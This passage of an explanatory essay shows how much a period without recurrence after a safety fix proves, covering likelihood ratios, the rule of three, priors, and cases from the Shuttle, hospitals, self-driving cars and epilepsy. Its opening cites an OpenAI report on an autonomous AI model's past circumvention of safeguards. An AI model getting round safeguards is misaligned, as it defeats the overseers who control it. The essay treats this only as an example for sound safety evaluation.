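# What a period without recurrence shows about a safety fix

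## What is being claimed when a failure has not happened again

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since OpenAI gave some of its staff renewed access to an AI model that works on its own for long stretches. Car makers, hospitals and software firms make similar statements. In each, a system failed dangerously, somebody changed something to stop it, and the failure has not come back.

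The *fix* is the change made to prevent the failure from happening again, whether that is a repaired part, a retrained model, a new safeguard or a new rule about how people may use the system. A *recurrence* is a repeat of the failure, even if it comes about by a different route. The *quiet period* is the time, or the number of trials, after the fix in which nobody recorded a recurrence. A quiet period can be anything from worthless to nearly decisive as evidence that the fix worked, depending partly on statistics and partly on what happened during it.

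### Four conclusions from one record

People use a quiet period to support at least four conclusions, and each asks more of the record than the one before it:

1. *Reduction*: something made the failure rarer than it was.
2. *Bound*: the failure now happens less often than some stated figure, say once in 10,000 uses.
3. *Removal*: the fix took away the cause.
4. *Impossibility*: the failure cannot recur.

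Reduction leaves open what did the reducing (the fix, the weather, a drop in the number of users) and how far it went. A bound puts a number on the risk that remains, which a regulator can set against the harm that one failure would do. Removal is a claim about mechanism, and it gives the fix the credit. Even a true removal leaves room for the same failure from some other cause, and impossibility rules that out too. (The ordering is one of ambition, not strict logic: a fix can remove one cause while another keeps the failure rate above the stated figure.)

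The main engines of the Space Shuttle show how different these conclusions can be. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix for the presidential commission on the 1986 loss of Challenger, reports about 16 serious engine failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen occurred in the first half of that time and three in the second, while engineers worked through the faults. If the failure rate had stayed constant, a split at least that favourable to the second half would occur about one time in a hundred, so the record is good evidence that the rate fell. Feynman accepted that the engineers had probably solved many of the problems. But he wrote that for some of them "the fix may not have addressed the true cause", and he thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. For an engine that runs 500 seconds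 per mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance on each mission.

To say that a failure is now impossible is to make a claim about every future use in every situation the system might meet, and no finite record can prove that. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, finds this point in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, and probability theory has not removed the problem. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen $n$ times in a row. If we start by treating every possible frequency of sunrise as equally likely, the answer is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which after 30 sunrises is 31/32, or about 97%. On the same assumption, the probability that the sun will rise *forever* is zero, even after a million sunrises, because the assumption spreads all the probability over a continuous range of frequencies and leaves none for the single value of exactly 100%.

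Harold Jeffreys fixed this in 1939 by putting half of the initial probability on "always". The probability of the universal claim after $n$ sunrises is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which approaches one but never reaches it. So after thirty clean trials, the probability of "this will never fail" is either 0 or 97%, depending on what the assessor assumed before the first trial. Costa observes that the data cannot determine how much probability to put on "always" at the start.

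Dijkstra described the same limit for software in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*. He said that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", and he wanted programmers to prove their programs correct instead. His claim about testing is a little overstated because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, tests can prove a function correct if it accepts only a finite set of inputs and someone tries them all. Nobody can try every input to a car on public roads or an AI model working on open-ended tasks.

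### A car that fails on cold mornings

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an everyday case. Suppose a car fails to start on about half of freezing mornings but always starts on warmer ones. In April, a mechanic replaces a sensor. The car starts every morning through the end of June, and the owner tells friends that the mechanic has fixed it.

The *failure* is a morning when the engine does not start, and the fix is the new sensor. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, counted in trials, hours, miles or encounters. It is never counted in calendar time, since a car locked in a garage for a month has no exposure. The *triggering situation* is a circumstance in which the unfixed system would fail with appreciable probability, here a freezing morning. The owner has made about 80 starts, but a strict count includes only starts at which the fault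 could have shown itself, and there are none because no start was on a freezing morning.

The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and it depends on the mix of situations. In a month of 30 starts with ten freezing mornings, the unfixed car fails about five times, or once in six starts. In a mild month, its failure rate is zero. The *detection probability* is the chance that somebody would have noticed a recurrence and counted it. If the owner's daughter drives the car to work and, on a bad morning, just turns the key again until the engine starts, the owner's record shows no failures whether or not the sensor works.

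The space shuttle had a similar weakness, with far worse consequences. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. According to figures in the Los Angeles Times (1986), only four of 21 launches at 61°F or warmer showed signs of heat damage to the rings, while every launch below 61°F did. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any previous launch. The 17 warm-weather launches without damage gave almost no evidence of how the rings would perform at that temperature.

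### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable when that hypothesis is true than when its rival is. The size of the gap matters as well as its direction, and the *likelihood ratio* measures it. For a quiet period the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{no recorded recurrence, if the fix works})}{P(\text{no recorded recurrence, if it does not})}$$

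A ratio of 1 means the quiet period is no evidence either way. The essay *Absence of Evidence* applies the same definition to unicorns. If there is a 99% chance that people would have found unicorns had they existed, the probability of finding none is 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they do not, a ratio of 100 to 1 against their existence.

Turning the ratio into a degree of belief also requires a *prior*, the probabilities one held before the quiet period. The ratio multiplies the prior odds. If someone gave the mechanic a one in ten chance of having found the fault (odds of 1 to 9), a quiet period with a ratio of 73 raises the odds to 73 to 9, a probability of about 89%.

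Suppose nobody observes a recurrence for 30 days. For simplicity, assume that a working fix stops the failure entirely, that somebody notices every recurrence, and that without a working fix failures arrive independently at a steady average of $\lambda$ per day. The top of the fraction is then 1, the bottom is $e^{-30\lambda}$, and the ratio is $e^{30\lambda}$.

| Failures without a working fix | Expected in 30 days | Chance of a quiet month anyway | Likelihood ratio |
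|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 30 | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Once a week | 4.3 | 1.4% | 73 |
| Once in 30 days | 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Once a year | 0.08 | 92% | 1.09 |
| Only in a situation that did not arise | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Every row describes a month without a failure. If the failure used to happen daily, that month all but rules out the idea that nothing has changed. If it used to happen yearly, the month raises someone's confidence in the fix from 50% to 52%. If the triggering situation never arose, the month doesn't change their confidence at all. The same reasoning applies to the car, with freezing mornings in place of days. The unfixed car fails on half of those mornings, so each one that passes without trouble doubles the ratio. Ten of them in January give a ratio of 1,024. The ratio for the owner's spring is 1 because it had no freezing mornings.

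NASA habitually cited earlier successful flights as a reason to accept the same risk again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A player survives the first pull with probability 5/6 if one of the six chambers is loaded, and with certainty if the gun is empty. Survival is therefore only weak evidence that the gun is empty, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

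Two of the simplifying assumptions matter a good deal. One is that somebody notices every recurrence. If people notice only one in four, the once-a-week failure produces about one recorded failure in the month instead of four, and the ratio drops from 73 to 2.9.

The other is that the fix either works completely or does nothing. If the fix might instead have halved the rate of the weekly failure, a month without a failure favours complete success over halving by a ratio of only 8.5. If the alternative is a 99% cut, the ratio is 1.04. The same 30 days are strong evidence that the fix reduced the failure rate, but almost no evidence on whether it removed the cause or made the failure a hundred times rarer. Statisticians therefore report a clean record with an *upper bound*, the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at a stated confidence level.

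### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong. If it were true, a quiet period could never count for anything. Donald Rumsfeld, as US defense secretary, used it about the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and people also use it about risks that have not yet shown up. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows the mistake in a few lines. Suppose bear tracks in the snow around a cabin are more probable if a bear has visited than if none has. Then clean snow must be more probable if no bear has visited, because on each hypothesis the chances of tracks and of no tracks add up to one. Anyone who sees clean snow should therefore think a visit less likely than before.

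The argument has two conditions that matter for a fix. First, somebody has to have looked. A person who never checks the snow sees no tracks whether or not the bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Second, one has to use everything one knows. Stephens imagines a guest at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. For anyone who knows about the guest, clean snow is not evidence that the bear stayed away. Likewise, if a failure leaves no mark in the logs, clean logs are not evidence that it has stopped. The argument also gives only the direction in which the evidence should move a belief. The size of that move depends on the likelihood ratio and may be very small.

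Medical statisticians used the slogan more narrowly, to warn against concluding from a nonsignificant result that two treatments are equally effective. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the sample-size calculation had shown that 1,800 were needed. If there had been a clinically worthwhile difference, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The investigators found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective. But by the usual convention, equal treatments also produce a "significant" difference about 5% of the time, by chance. The null result therefore had a probability of about 95% whether the treatments were equal or differed by a clinically worthwhile amount, so its likelihood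 ratio was about 1.

By contrast, a null result from a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference has a ratio of 95 to 10, or 9.5, and is respectable evidence that no such difference exists. Trials of that size were uncommon. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials without a significant result in which only 30% had a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence" of a link to ask first whether there is any information at all.

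The absence of a recurrence is evidence that a fix worked if and only if, without a working fix, a recurrence would have been expected and somebody would have seen it. Philosophers have looked for readings of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" that are consistent with this. Elliott Sober takes it to mean that absence is typically not *much* evidence, which is true of one month without a failure that used to happen about once a year. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests that absence is typically not *objective* evidence, because objective evidence requires objective likelihoods. That worry has some force when a failure has happened only once. Nobody then knows the old failure rate with any precision, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing no recurrence without a working fix, is largely the assessor's guess.

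The opposite mistake is to read quiet as a sign of danger. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses Earl Warren's wartime argument that the lack of sabotage confirmed the existence of a Fifth Column, a hidden body of saboteurs. An absence of sabotage is more likely if there are no saboteurs, even though saboteurs might well bide their time. A critic of a fix is often right that a quiet month is very weak evidence that the fix worked. But to count that month as evidence against the fix, the critic would have to show that quiet was more likely if the fault was still there than if the fix had worked.

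### What to ask of a quiet period

How much exposure does the record cover, in starts or miles or sessions? Compared with what? That means the failure rate before the fix, in the same units, and it also means saying whether the rival hypothesis is an unchanged system or a partly improved one. In which situations did the system run, and how many of them were of the triggering kind? How well was anyone watching, and what had they agreed to count? (OpenAI's statement covers only *serious* circumventions.)

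It also matters which version of the system produced the record. OpenAI kept tuning its safeguards during the weeks without a recurrence, so its record covers a series of slightly different systems. The car's owner has the same difficulty if the garage adjusts the engine again in October, because the car will then be slightly different at the first frost from how it was when it started every morning in June.

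## How rare the failure could still be after a clean record

Suppose a hospital changes a procedure after an accident, and the next 100 patients come to no harm. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may well be higher. If the new procedure still harmed one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no accidents in 100 patients. If it harmed one in 20, the chance would be only 0.6%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against high failure rates but not against low ones. The upper bound is the highest rate the assessor still considers plausible.

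### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance of failure in a single trial. Assume that it is the same in every trial and that one trial has no effect on another. The chance that a trial goes well is $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ trials in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. By convention, statisticians stop treating a failure rate as plausible once it gives the clean record a chance of less than 5%. The upper bound is then the value of $p$ that solves

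$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $np \approx 3$ and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean trials, and 0.3% after 1,000. The approximation is close even for short records. For 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

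The same method works for hours or miles. If failures arrive at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ of about $3/T$. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. Its natural logarithm is about −4.6, so the bound becomes $4.6/n$ or $4.6/T$. Going from 95% to 99% confidence therefore takes only about 50% more clean exposure, while lowering the bound tenfold at the same confidence level takes ten times as much.

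Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to surgeons' claims of zero deaths in keyhole operations. The accident these surgeons feared most was an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. None of the published series of appendix and gallbladder operations that Eypasch examined had recorded one. Even so, the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% for a series of about 750 patients to 12% for one of about 25. Eypasch thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call an operation the method of choice on the basis of one such series.

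The record after a fix is often short too. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital where a misplaced feeding tube caused a serious incident. The hospital estimated the old rate at two complications in about 500 insertions, or 0.4%. It then required a consultant radiologist to check an X-ray before anyone used the tube, and the next 125 insertions produced no known complication. The upper bound on the new rate is 2.4%, six times the old rate. Lowering that bound to 0.4% would take 750 clean insertions, or about a year at the hospital's usual pace. Even at the old rate, there was a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions.

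### What the 95% means

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. As *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* explains, classical statistics treats the rate as a fixed unknown number and doesn't assign probabilities to its possible values, which would require a prior.

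The distinction matters when people choose which records to show. If 100 hospitals each make a fix that leaves a failure rate of 4%, and each then treats 100 patients, about two will have a clean record by luck. If only those two publish, every published claim that the failure rate is at most 3% will be false.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A short series has a higher bound than a long one, but as Eypasch points out, this does not make the operation more dangerous. The two can be confused in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects found only after a drug is on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. If the effect was not seen in any of 300 trial patients, the rule gives 1%, even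 if the true figure is one in a million.

Quigley and colleagues propose $2/(5n)$ as a best estimate of the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure, to be given alongside the worst case. In the feeding-tube example this gives 0.32%, a little under the old 0.4%, and they take it to suggest that the new procedure reduced the risk. That seems too generous, because the formula depends only on the number of clean trials and drops below 0.4% as soon as 101 insertions in a row go well. Even if the failure rate were still 0.4%, there would be a 67% chance of that.

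Whether a bound is low enough also depends on the number of failures it allows, which is the bound multiplied by the amount of future use. If a firm tests a product 1,000 times without a failure, the bound is 0.3% per use. If the firm then sells the product for a million uses, it cannot rule out about 3,000 failures among its customers.

### Predicting the next stretch of use

People who ask about a fix often care less about the failure rate than about whether the next month will be as quiet as the last one. A Bayesian calculation can address that directly, but it requires choosing a prior. The simplest choice is the *uniform* prior, which Laplace used for the sunrise and which treats every failure rate as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, Bayes' rule gives the failure rate $p$ a probability density of $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, which is high near zero and falls quickly. About 95% of the probability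 lies below $3/n$. This is the same bound as the rule of three, but the Bayesian calculation lets us say that the failure rate is probably below it.

For any given $p$, the chance that the next $m$ trials are all clean is $(1-p)^m$. Averaging this over the curve gives

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $m=1$ this is Laplace's formula for tomorrow's sunrise. For a long record, what matters is how the next stretch compares in length with the clean one behind it:

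| Length of the next stretch | Chance that it is clean too |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean record ($m = n/10$) | about 91% |
| Equal to the clean record ($m = n$) | about 50% |
| Ten times the clean record ($m = 10n$) | about 9% |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same result for continuous time. An observer who starts in what they call "complete ignorance" and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should assign probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ to another $t$ failure-free hours. On this reasoning, if three months pass without a failure after a fix, there is a 50% chance that the next three will too.

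That forecast is bleak, in large part because the uniform prior rules out a complete fix from the start. Jeffreys's prior instead puts half of the probability on the failure never happening again. After 1,000 clean trials, it gives a 99.9% chance that the next 10,000 will be clean, compared with 9% under the uniform prior.

### No neutral starting point

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that no prior is neutral when the record is clean. Their example, which comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-ray images. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on the new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old risk.

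Statisticians commonly describe beliefs about a probability with the *beta* family of curves, which are proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Each clean trial adds 1 to $b$. Several members of the family are treated as neutral: $a=b=1$ is the uniform prior, $a=b=\tfrac12$ is also popular, and some statisticians let both numbers go to zero. The choice makes little difference in many applications, but it determines the answer when there have been no failures. For the contrast agent, the value that the risk has a 95% chance of being below ranges from 1.8%, with the uniform prior, to as close to zero as one likes. These priors are also hard to believe, because each puts half of its probability on a risk above 50%, and nobody expects a new contrast agent to harm most of the people who receive it.

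Winkler and colleagues prefer an *informative* prior, which is based on what the assessor believes. In their example, the assessor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one (0.15%) and is 95% sure the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two judgements has $a=0.042$ and $b=27.96$. After 167 clean patients, the expected risk is 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance it is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

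They are right that real knowledge should count, but the example also shows how an informative prior can go wrong. The expected risk has dropped sevenfold, although even the old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. That is too little evidence to justify so large a drop. The drop comes from the shape of the curve, which puts about two-thirds of the probability on a risk below one in a million before any patient has received the agent. An assessor who supplied only the two judgements may not have intended this. It is worth working out what else such a prior implies before relying on it.

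Their other argument is that a cautious estimate can lead to an incautious conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and no false positives had yet been seen. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for that rate, which implies a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A prior based on expert advice gives an expected rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of 5.3%, almost three times as high. The supposedly conservative bound made the positive result look less alarming than it was. Anyone who uses an upper bound in a further calculation should check whether a higher or lower value is the cautious choice.

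### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety requirements are so strict that no feasible clean record could show that a system meets them. The best known is from civil aviation, where a critical system should suffer a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion ($10^9$) hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

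By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system running continuously. Under the Bayesian formula, an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate still needs a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and they note that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

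Engineers can improve a system by removing faults as they find them, but it gets steadily harder to show how good the system has become. Frequent faults tend to turn up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini report that by the 40th failure of a command and control program, it had run for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it had run for 70 times the estimate at that point. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program and found that it would need 23 repairs to reach their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

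A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out using failure data except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the change. Failure-free hours from before a fix therefore do not simply count as evidence about the repaired system.

Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely receive inputs. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 16 days of testing. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it would still take over a million years. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then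 whether the simulation is accurate and whether the test judges each output correctly.

They also complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How low a rate one can demonstrate depends on how much failure-free operation one can observe and what else one knows about the system. A strong enough prior can in principle make up for a short test. But in their 1993 example, an assessor who wants even odds on a million hours without failure, and will test for only a thousand, must give it nearly those odds before the test begins. Nearly all of the assessor's confidence then comes from whatever justified that initial belief.

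### Miles for automated cars

The same arithmetic shaped an early debate about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers would need millions of miles of test driving, if not billions, to demonstrate safety. Its best-known figure, quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), is 275 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than human drivers in the United States, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

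At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. If all of those miles had passed without a death, the upper bound on the death rate would have been roughly 200 times the human rate. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is clearly right for deaths, but human drivers cause injuries about 70 times as often, so around 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to put the upper bound on the injury rate at the human rate.

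Showing that automated cars are better than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from RAND, where Kalra and Paddock worked, that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. It objects that RAND's model, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, because the rule of three does not use the bell curve.

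A large enough fleet could reach this target, unlike the aviation one. With 2,500 cars instead of 100, the test would take six months instead of 12.5 years. The same 2,500 cars would need about 137 years to accumulate the 3 billion hours for the aviation target.

### Which way the bound errs

Every figure so far rests on assumptions that a real quiet period may not satisfy. When one of them fails, the calculated bound is wrong in a direction that one can often predict:

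| Assumption | How it can fail | The calculated bound is |
|---|---|---|
| Trials are independent | Many trials nearly repeat one another | too low |
| The failure rate is constant | The rate rises during the record | too low for the system as it is now |
| | The rate falls during the record | too high for the system as it is now |
| Future use resembles past use | Future use is more demanding | too low |
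| | Future use is milder | too high |
| Somebody sees and counts every failure | Some failures go unnoticed | too low |

If the failure rate changes over the period, $3/n$ is still a valid bound on its *average*, because for any given average, a clean record is most probable when the rate is constant. But the bound may not hold for the current rate. If staff follow a new safety rule carefully in the first month and carelessly by the sixth, the average failure rate over the six months will be lower than the next month's rate.

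Errors that make the bound too low multiply. With 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If half of those trials repeated the other half, only 500 count. If people would also have noticed only one failure in four, those 500 are equivalent to 125 fully observed trials, and the bound is 2.4%.

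## Whether the fix explains the quiet period

An upper bound on the failure rate depends only on what happened after the fix, so the same quiet period would give the same bound even if nobody had changed anything. To credit the fix, one has to compare the quiet period with how often the system failed before, and then consider whether something else could have made the difference.

### How long a useless fix can look good

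Programmers know this problem from faults that crash a program only on some runs. Somebody changes the code, runs the test a few more times and sees no crash. McKenney (2017) points out in *Is Parallel Programming Hard* that the change may have made the fault rarer without removing it, removed only one of several related faults, or had nothing to do with the fault.

He works out how many clean runs it takes to make luck an unlikely explanation. Suppose the test used to fail on 10% of runs. If the change did nothing, each run still passes with probability 0.9, and the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $0.9^n$. That chance is 1.08% after 43 runs and 0.97% after 44, so a useless fix would look this good less than 1% of the time once the test has passed 44 times. For any old failure rate $f$, the number of runs is

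$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-f)}$$

If a test used to fail 30% of the time and its runs are independent, it would pass 13 times in a row without a fix only about 1% of the time. For a test that used to fail 1% of the time, a streak that unlikely would take about 460 runs.

Those runs are evidence of *some* improvement, which may be small. If the programmer wants to show that a 30% failure rate has fallen at least tenfold, the fix has to be compared with a program that fails 3% of the time, and that takes 152 clean runs instead of 13. (This is the upper-bound calculation from the previous section, at 99% confidence.)

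A record that includes recurrences can still show an improvement. In another of McKenney's examples, a test fails about once an hour before a fix and twice in 24 hours after it. If the failure rate had not changed, about 24 failures would be expected, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 85 million. The two recurrences prove that the program still has a fault, but something has clearly made failures rarer.

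McKenney writes that after 44 clean runs there is a "99% probability that our fix was actually a real improvement". This is a common misreading of the result. If the fix did nothing, there would be a 1% chance of seeing 44 clean runs. The chance that the fix did nothing, given those runs, also depends on the prior probability that the fix works.

Suppose programmers attempt 1,000 repairs of faults like this one, and one attempt in ten removes the fault while the others do nothing. All 100 real repairs pass the 44 runs, but so do about nine of the 900 useless ones, so about 92% of the repairs that pass are real. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, ten real repairs and about ten useless ones pass, so only about half of those that pass are real. McKenney's 99% is correct for someone who gave the repair even odds before the first run, but much too high for a programmer who was guessing.

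### When the old rate rests on a few failures

McKenney treats the old failure rate as known, which is reasonable for a test that a computer can run hundreds of times. But there may have been only one or two serious accidents before the fix, so a rate calculated from them could easily be several times too high or too low.

There is a way to make the comparison without knowing the old rate. Suppose the system failed $k$ times in an amount of exposure $T_0$ before the fix, and not at all in an amount $T$ after it. If nothing changed, each of those $k$ failures could equally well have occurred at any point in the whole stretch $T_0+T$. The chance that a particular failure fell in the earlier part is $T_0/(T_0+T)$, and the chance that all of them did is

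$$\left(\frac{T_0}{T_0+T}\right)^k$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for $T$ gives the quiet period that would be surprising if the fix had done nothing:

| Failures before the fix | Quiet period needed | The same, in average gaps between the old failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 $T_0$ | 19 |
| 2 | 3.5 $T_0$ | 6.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 $T_0$ | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.82 $T_0$ | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 $T_0$ | 3.5 |

A system that ran for one year and failed once must therefore run for another 19 years without a failure. If nothing changed, the failure was equally likely to come in any of the 20 years, so the chance that it came in the first is 1 in 20. With more failures, the figure in the right-hand column falls towards 3, matching the rule of three. The upper rows require a longer wait because so few failures leave the old rate uncertain.

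The hospital with the misplaced feeding tubes had two complications in about 500 insertions before the new X-ray rule and none in 125 after it. If the rule had no effect, there would still be a 64% chance that both complications came before it. Because the old rate is only an estimate, the hospital would need about 1,700 insertions without a complication to make luck an unlikely explanation, instead of the 750 that would be enough if the old rate were known exactly.

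The result also depends on where the earlier period begins. Suppose a machine runs for 23 months without trouble and then fails three times in its 24th month, after which an engineer repairs it. If $T_0$ is the whole 24 months, the quiet period has to be about 41 months. If $T_0$ is only the bad month, it has to be less than two. The short period is legitimate if something happened at the start of that month, such as a software update that introduced the fault, because the earlier months were then not exposure to it. It is not legitimate to start the clock at the first failure and still count that failure among the three. (Stopping the clock at the last failure, because the repair followed at once, does no harm. The formula still holds.)

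### The epilepsy rule

When a patient's seizures stop after starting a new epilepsy drug, doctors have to decide how long to wait before crediting the drug. *Definition of drug resistant epilepsy* (Kwan, Arzimanoglou and colleagues, 2009) presents a rule proposed by a task force of the International League Against Epilepsy. The patient counts as seizure-free after going without any seizure for 12 months, or for three times the longest gap between seizures in the 12 months before treatment, whichever is longer.

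A patient who used to go up to six months between seizures therefore has to go 18 months without one. Another patient in the worked examples had two seizures in nine months and then none for a year on a new drug, but the outcome is still "undetermined" because the rule requires 27 months. The rule doesn't apply to someone who has had only one seizure, since there is no gap to measure. A seizure during a fever or after a bad night's sleep counts against the drug, but a relapse in a patient who had not been taking it properly does not.

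The basis for the 12-month minimum is practical rather than statistical. In the studies that Kwan and colleagues cite, only complete freedom from seizures, usually for at least 12 months, was consistently associated with a better quality of life, and in many countries even one seizure a year restricts a person's driving. The factor of three comes from the rule of three. Kwan and colleagues write that a seizure-free period that meets this factor makes it 95% certain that the patient's seizures have at least become less frequent.

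However, the rule of three applies to the *average* gap, calculated from a known rate, while the epilepsy rule uses the *longest* gap that the patient happened to have. These can be very different. If seizures come at random at a steady rate, and a patient has had $m$ gaps between them, the chance that a useless drug passes the three-times test is

$$\frac{6}{(m+1)(m+2)(m+3)}$$

With one gap, the fewest the rule accepts, this chance is 25%, which matches the before-and-after formula for one failure and a quiet period of $3T_0$. The chance is 10% with two gaps, 5% with three, and well below 1% with ten. The rule's 95% figure is therefore right for a patient with four recorded seizures, and so three gaps, but too high for a patient with two seizures and too low for one with many.

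The *International veterinary epilepsy task force consensus proposal*, which discusses the rule for dogs and cats, notes that only patients with frequent seizures reach the 95%. *Revising the Rule Of Three For Inferring Seizure Freedom* (Westover, Cormier and colleagues, 2011) concluded that strict statistical reasoning generally calls for a much longer wait. Kwan and colleagues themselves concede that in theory doctors would have to follow patients with rare seizures for many years, but they chose a shorter period because such a long wait would be unworkable in a clinic or a trial. The shorter period is sensible for deciding about treatment, but it means that passing the test can be a good reason to keep taking a drug without being strong evidence that the drug stopped the seizures.

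Seizure counts also vary considerably without any change in treatment. Chiang, Vannucci and colleagues (2018), in *Epilepsy as a dynamic disease*, warn that a change in the count may be natural variation around an unchanged risk, and that doctors may then adjust a drug unnecessarily. This variation matters more because patients and doctors are most likely to try something new after a bad spell.

### Fixes follow bad spells

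People usually fix things after failures, often after several close together. Such a cluster is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so the next period tends to be better even if the fix is useless. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

If 1,000 road junctions are equally dangerous and average two crashes each every three years, about 53 of them will have five or more crashes in a given three-year period by chance alone. Those 53 will average about 5.4 crashes each. If the council then puts up warning signs at them and the signs have no effect, they will still average only about two crashes over the next three years, a fall of 63%, because they were never more dangerous than the rest.

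Real junctions do differ, so some of the excess at the worst ones is genuine and will persist, but it is hard to work out how much. *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990) describes the method that road engineers use. Hauer defines a site's "unsafety" as the number of accidents one should expect there in a given period. Nobody can observe this number directly, so he estimates it from the site's own accident record and from what happens at similar sites, which he calls the *reference population*.

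Let $x$ be the number of accidents recorded at the site, $E$ the average expected number among similar sites, and $V$ the variance of the expected number from one of those sites to another. The estimate is a weighted average of the two clues:

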